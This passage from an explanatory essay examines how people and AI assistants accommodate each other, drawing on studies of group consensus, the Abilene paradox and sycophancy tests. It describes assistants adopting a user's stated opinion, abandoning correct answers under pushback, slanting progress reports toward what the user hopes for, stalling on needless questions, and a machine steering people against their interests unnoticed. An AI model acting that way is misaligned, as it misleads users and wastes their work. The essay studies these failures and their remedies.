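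Drift can occur without any such aim. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired participants wrote their descriptions separately, then saw their partner's description and how similar the two were. Groups with only people gradually settled on similar wording.

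| Share of agents in the group | Change in final agreement, compared with people only |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

In the middle groups, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents made up three quarters of the group, agreement recovered, but the groups described things the agents' way. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The agents had started with similar descriptions and changed them less, so the people did most of the adapting.

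Direct observations like this of people and language models adapting to each other are rare. But these were made in groups, where a person could meet several agents that all used similar words. A single user talks to only one assistant, although that assistant may be talking to millions of other people in much the same way.

### Agreeing on what neither wanted

*The Abilene Paradox*, a 1974 article by the management professor Jerry Harvey, describes a hot Sunday in Coleman, Texas. Harvey and his wife were playing dominoes with her parents when her father suggested driving to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea, and Harvey and his mother-in-law agreed. They drove 106 miles there and back through a dust storm, in a car without air conditioning, for a bad meal. Afterwards, they discovered that all four would rather have stayed at home. Harvey's father-in-law had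 suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

Nobody in the story got stuck, but the failure has the same cause as a stall from mutual yielding, since each person gave way to a wish that nobody had. It is harder to notice than a stall because everyone agrees and something gets done.

Suppose Ana wants a two-page report. She guesses that a proper report needs appendices, so she asks the assistant whether to add some. The assistant would have recommended two pages, but it takes her question as a request and writes the appendices. She takes their quality as proof that the report needed them. If the assistant had first given her its recommendation, they would have found that they agreed.

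Harvey also describes a company whose president, vice-president for research and research manager each privately believed that a project would fail. Each kept quiet because the others seemed committed, and the manager wrote ambiguous progress reports that his superiors could interpret as they liked. An assistant that slants its reports toward what the user seems to hope for could keep a bad project going in the same way.

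Harvey's evidence consists of anecdotes and consulting cases, all about people. The model tests show that assistants often adopt an opinion the user states. The paradox also requires the user to state an opinion they don't hold, and none of the scripted tests could measure how often that happens.

### Waiting for each other

A deadlock is easiest to imagine with an assistant that works unattended. Ana gives it a long task in the afternoon and goes home. Ten minutes later, it stops to ask which of two formats she prefers. She expects it to be working, so she doesn't check until the next morning, when she finds it has waited all night for her answer. In a live chat, the user and the assistant may each ask what the other would like, but that deadlock usually ends when the user gets impatient.

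Whether the assistant should ask or act depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong guess about the length of an answer wastes two minutes of Ana's time, and answering a question takes her 20 seconds. The assistant should then ask if its chance of guessing wrong is above one in six. If it correctly estimates that it is 69% likely to be right, it has a 31% chance of being wrong and should ask. If it has ignored her politeness and is 99% sure, it will go ahead without asking. So an assistant that misreads an accommodating remark also loses its reason to ask the question that could correct the mistake.

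Asking a question causes a longer delay when nobody is there to answer. In the overnight example, asking would delay the work by 15 hours, so almost any reasonable guess would be better if Ana can easily undo it. The assistant could also do the work that doesn't depend on the format, or produce both versions. It should still wait for her before doing something she couldn't undo, such as sending the report to a client.

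Asking Ana what she prefers doesn't help if she answers by accommodating the assistant again. If it asks "Do you mind short answers?", she may say no to be polite. "Which of these two answers is more useful?" is harder to answer out of politeness, because neither choice is obviously the considerate one. This is a reasonable inference from Kim and colleagues' study of joint choices between people, not a finding about people and assistants.

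### Testing the remedies

An assistant can state its assumptions, for example by telling Ana that it is keeping its answers short because she said that was fine. This makes the mistake visible and takes little of her time, but it relies on her to object. Suppose the assistant is correctly 69% sure that Ana wants short answers, and nobody who wants short answers would object. If 80% of those who want long answers would object, Ana's silence should raise that figure to 92%. If only 20% would object, her silence should raise it to 74%. The assistant therefore learns least from silence when users are most accommodating.

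Showing the working behind an answer has had mixed results. Huang and Zhang presented arithmetic answers to Sonnet 4.6 as if the model had written them. Pushback increased reversals of correct answers by 4 to 6 percentage points when the full derivation was included, and by 17 to 32 points when only the result and verdict were. But a derivation containing an error also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user expressed doubt. On new problems, the benefit for correct answers was no longer clear.

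Stable defaults deal with hunting because Ana can learn how the assistant behaves and allow for it. Benyon and Murray suggest that adaptive software should look for natural breaks in the work before it changes anything. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that simpler robots might be better because people could teach them more easily. The drawback of stable defaults is that a bad one stays in place until somebody changes it.

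Users could also decide when the system adapts. In *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, Jameson and Schwarzkopf had 18 people try two versions of a conference website, one that updated its recommendations automatically and one that left the updating to them. The users differed markedly, so a single policy may not suit everyone.

Holding firm can make agreement harder. Chen and colleagues told the agents in some groups to keep more to their own wording, and agreement fell by a further 10%, although the agents' ideas gained influence. Telling the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording made no clear difference to agreement and reduced the influence of their ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents with the most influence adapt early and hold steady later. An assistant could likewise learn Ana's preferences at the start of a project and then keep to them, but this wouldn't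 prevent drift if it had misread her.

Harvey's family would have stayed at home if they had been asked for their preferences before anyone made a suggestion, and had answered honestly. Someone who hasn't heard a proposal has nothing to give way to. The model tests support the same precaution for users. Many models move toward an answer that the user names, so Ana will learn more about what the assistant would recommend if she asks before sharing her own view. If each side commits to a view before seeing the other's, neither can accommodate the other by accident. But if Ana has no view yet, asking her for one first may only cause the deadlock sooner, and a draft would help her more.

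The remaining option is to let one side lead. The natural division is for Ana to lead on what she wants and the assistant to lead on details she doesn't care about. For example, it could choose a format and tell her which one it chose. This breaks the symmetry, as a rule about who goes first through a door does. But the assistant has to recognise which questions are details, because Ana may not notice if it leads her away from what she wants. In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, people followed a machine's lead without noticing that it was working against them.

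Neither the user nor the assistant should lead on questions of fact. If a user doubts a calculation, an assistant that always defers will give up correct answers, and one that never defers will keep its mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 usually did better by redoing the calculation, so its answer depended on the arithmetic rather than on who was more willing to give way.
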